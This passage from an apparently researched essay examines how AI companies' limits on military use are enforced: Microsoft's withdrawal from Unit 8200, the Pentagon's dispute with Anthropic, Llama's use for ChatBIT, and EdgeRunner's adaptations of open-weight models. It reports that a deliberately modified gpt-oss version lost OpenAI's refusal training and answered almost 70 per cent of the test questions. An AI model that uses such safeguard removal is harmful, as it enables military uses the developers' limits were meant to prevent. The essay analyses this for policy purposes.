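Microsoft based the withdrawal on its rule against mass surveillance of civilians, not on any rule about weapons, although SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit* relays Associated Press reporting that Azure had also supported AI systems tied to airstrikes. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and its other business with the ministry. Its final report of June 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, describes that other business as including cloud services and AI translation. Intelligence sources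 quoted in another Guardian article excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre said that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. If it did, the surveillance could continue without Microsoft.

The final report kept the earlier findings and listed promised changes, including closer review of national security deals before signing, a new review of how the company manages staff with foreign security clearances, and a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. The clearance review is relevant to AI companies that rely on cleared engineers, because an employee with a foreign clearance may be unable or unwilling to tell headquarters what the customer is doing.

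Still, a company did act against a military customer during a war, on incomplete evidence and without a court order. It took three reporting teams, well-placed sources and angry employees to bring that about. A similar use by the Pentagon would be harder to discover because American officials who leak classified information risk prison, though journalists did learn that Claude was part of Maven.

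### Models that anyone can download

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the company can't see how they use it. The company has no account to suspend, and the model doesn't run on its servers, where a classifier could check for forbidden uses. The licence still applies, but to enforce it the company has to discover the use, identify the user and find a court with jurisdiction over them. If the company ends the licence, the user still has a copy of the model.

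In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence and operational decisions. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company could do little more than call this use unauthorised. Reuters learned of the project because the researchers published a paper about it, and without that paper the project would probably have gone unnoticed. The researchers did not say in the paper whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

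EdgeRunner's military adaptations of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Mistral's Small 3.2 are a better-documented case, and they break no licence because both originals come under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. EdgeRunner's first version of the OpenAI model answered only 3 per cent of the veterans' questions, much like the original, but a further modified version answered almost 70 per cent. So OpenAI's training against such answers survived the first round of military adaptation but not a deliberate attempt to remove it. FitzGerald and colleagues tested question answering, and nothing in their results suggests that either model has chosen targets or controlled a weapon.

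### Whether unpoliced limits still matter

A defender of the companies could accept all of this and reply that published limits don't need policing, because most people in an army follow rules even when nobody is checking. A contracting officer who reads "no autonomous weapons" will usually buy something else rather than risk a scandal. Officials who want the forbidden use have to negotiate to have the prohibition removed, and the public can see them do so.

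The history of Anthropic's contract supports the first half of this. Anthropic could neither see nor prevent a breach, yet the Pentagon spent months trying to remove two exclusions. Officials would probably not have done so if they had expected to ignore them. They objected partly to the principle of a supplier setting terms, but the exclusions clearly had some effect. A written exclusion also gives an insider who sees a breach a specific promise to cite.

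The claim about openness is weaker. The dispute with Anthropic became public partly because both sides chose to talk. Google's terms were leaked, and xAI's are still not public. The Intercept published its documents, with many passages blacked out, 14 months after the companies signed the contracts, and only after a lawsuit. Anthropic's published ban on weapons work had given way to looser Pentagon terms that the public could not see. Officials did have to write contracts that got around the published limits, but they mostly did so in private.

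A rule that nobody enforces also works only on people who realise it applies to them. An officer who approves 200 targets at once, without opening the list, may believe that a human is in the loop. Wording such as "independently direct" gives that officer little reason to stop. A rule that "no weapon may fire at a target that a named person has not individually approved" would be hard to break by accident.

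How far the Pentagon can be trusted to restrain itself depends partly on its internal checks, which have been getting weaker. Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the department has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing and closed most of its programmes for protecting civilians. NPR reported that some of the department's projects also don't match its own AI tenets. It would be surprising if the Pentagon followed a supplier's rules more carefully than its own.

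A contract could make up for some of this by requiring a record of every approval, with the person's name and the time they spent. It could also let an inspector with the necessary clearance read the record, so the company would not need to see any secrets. None of the published clauses on autonomous weapons requires such a record.
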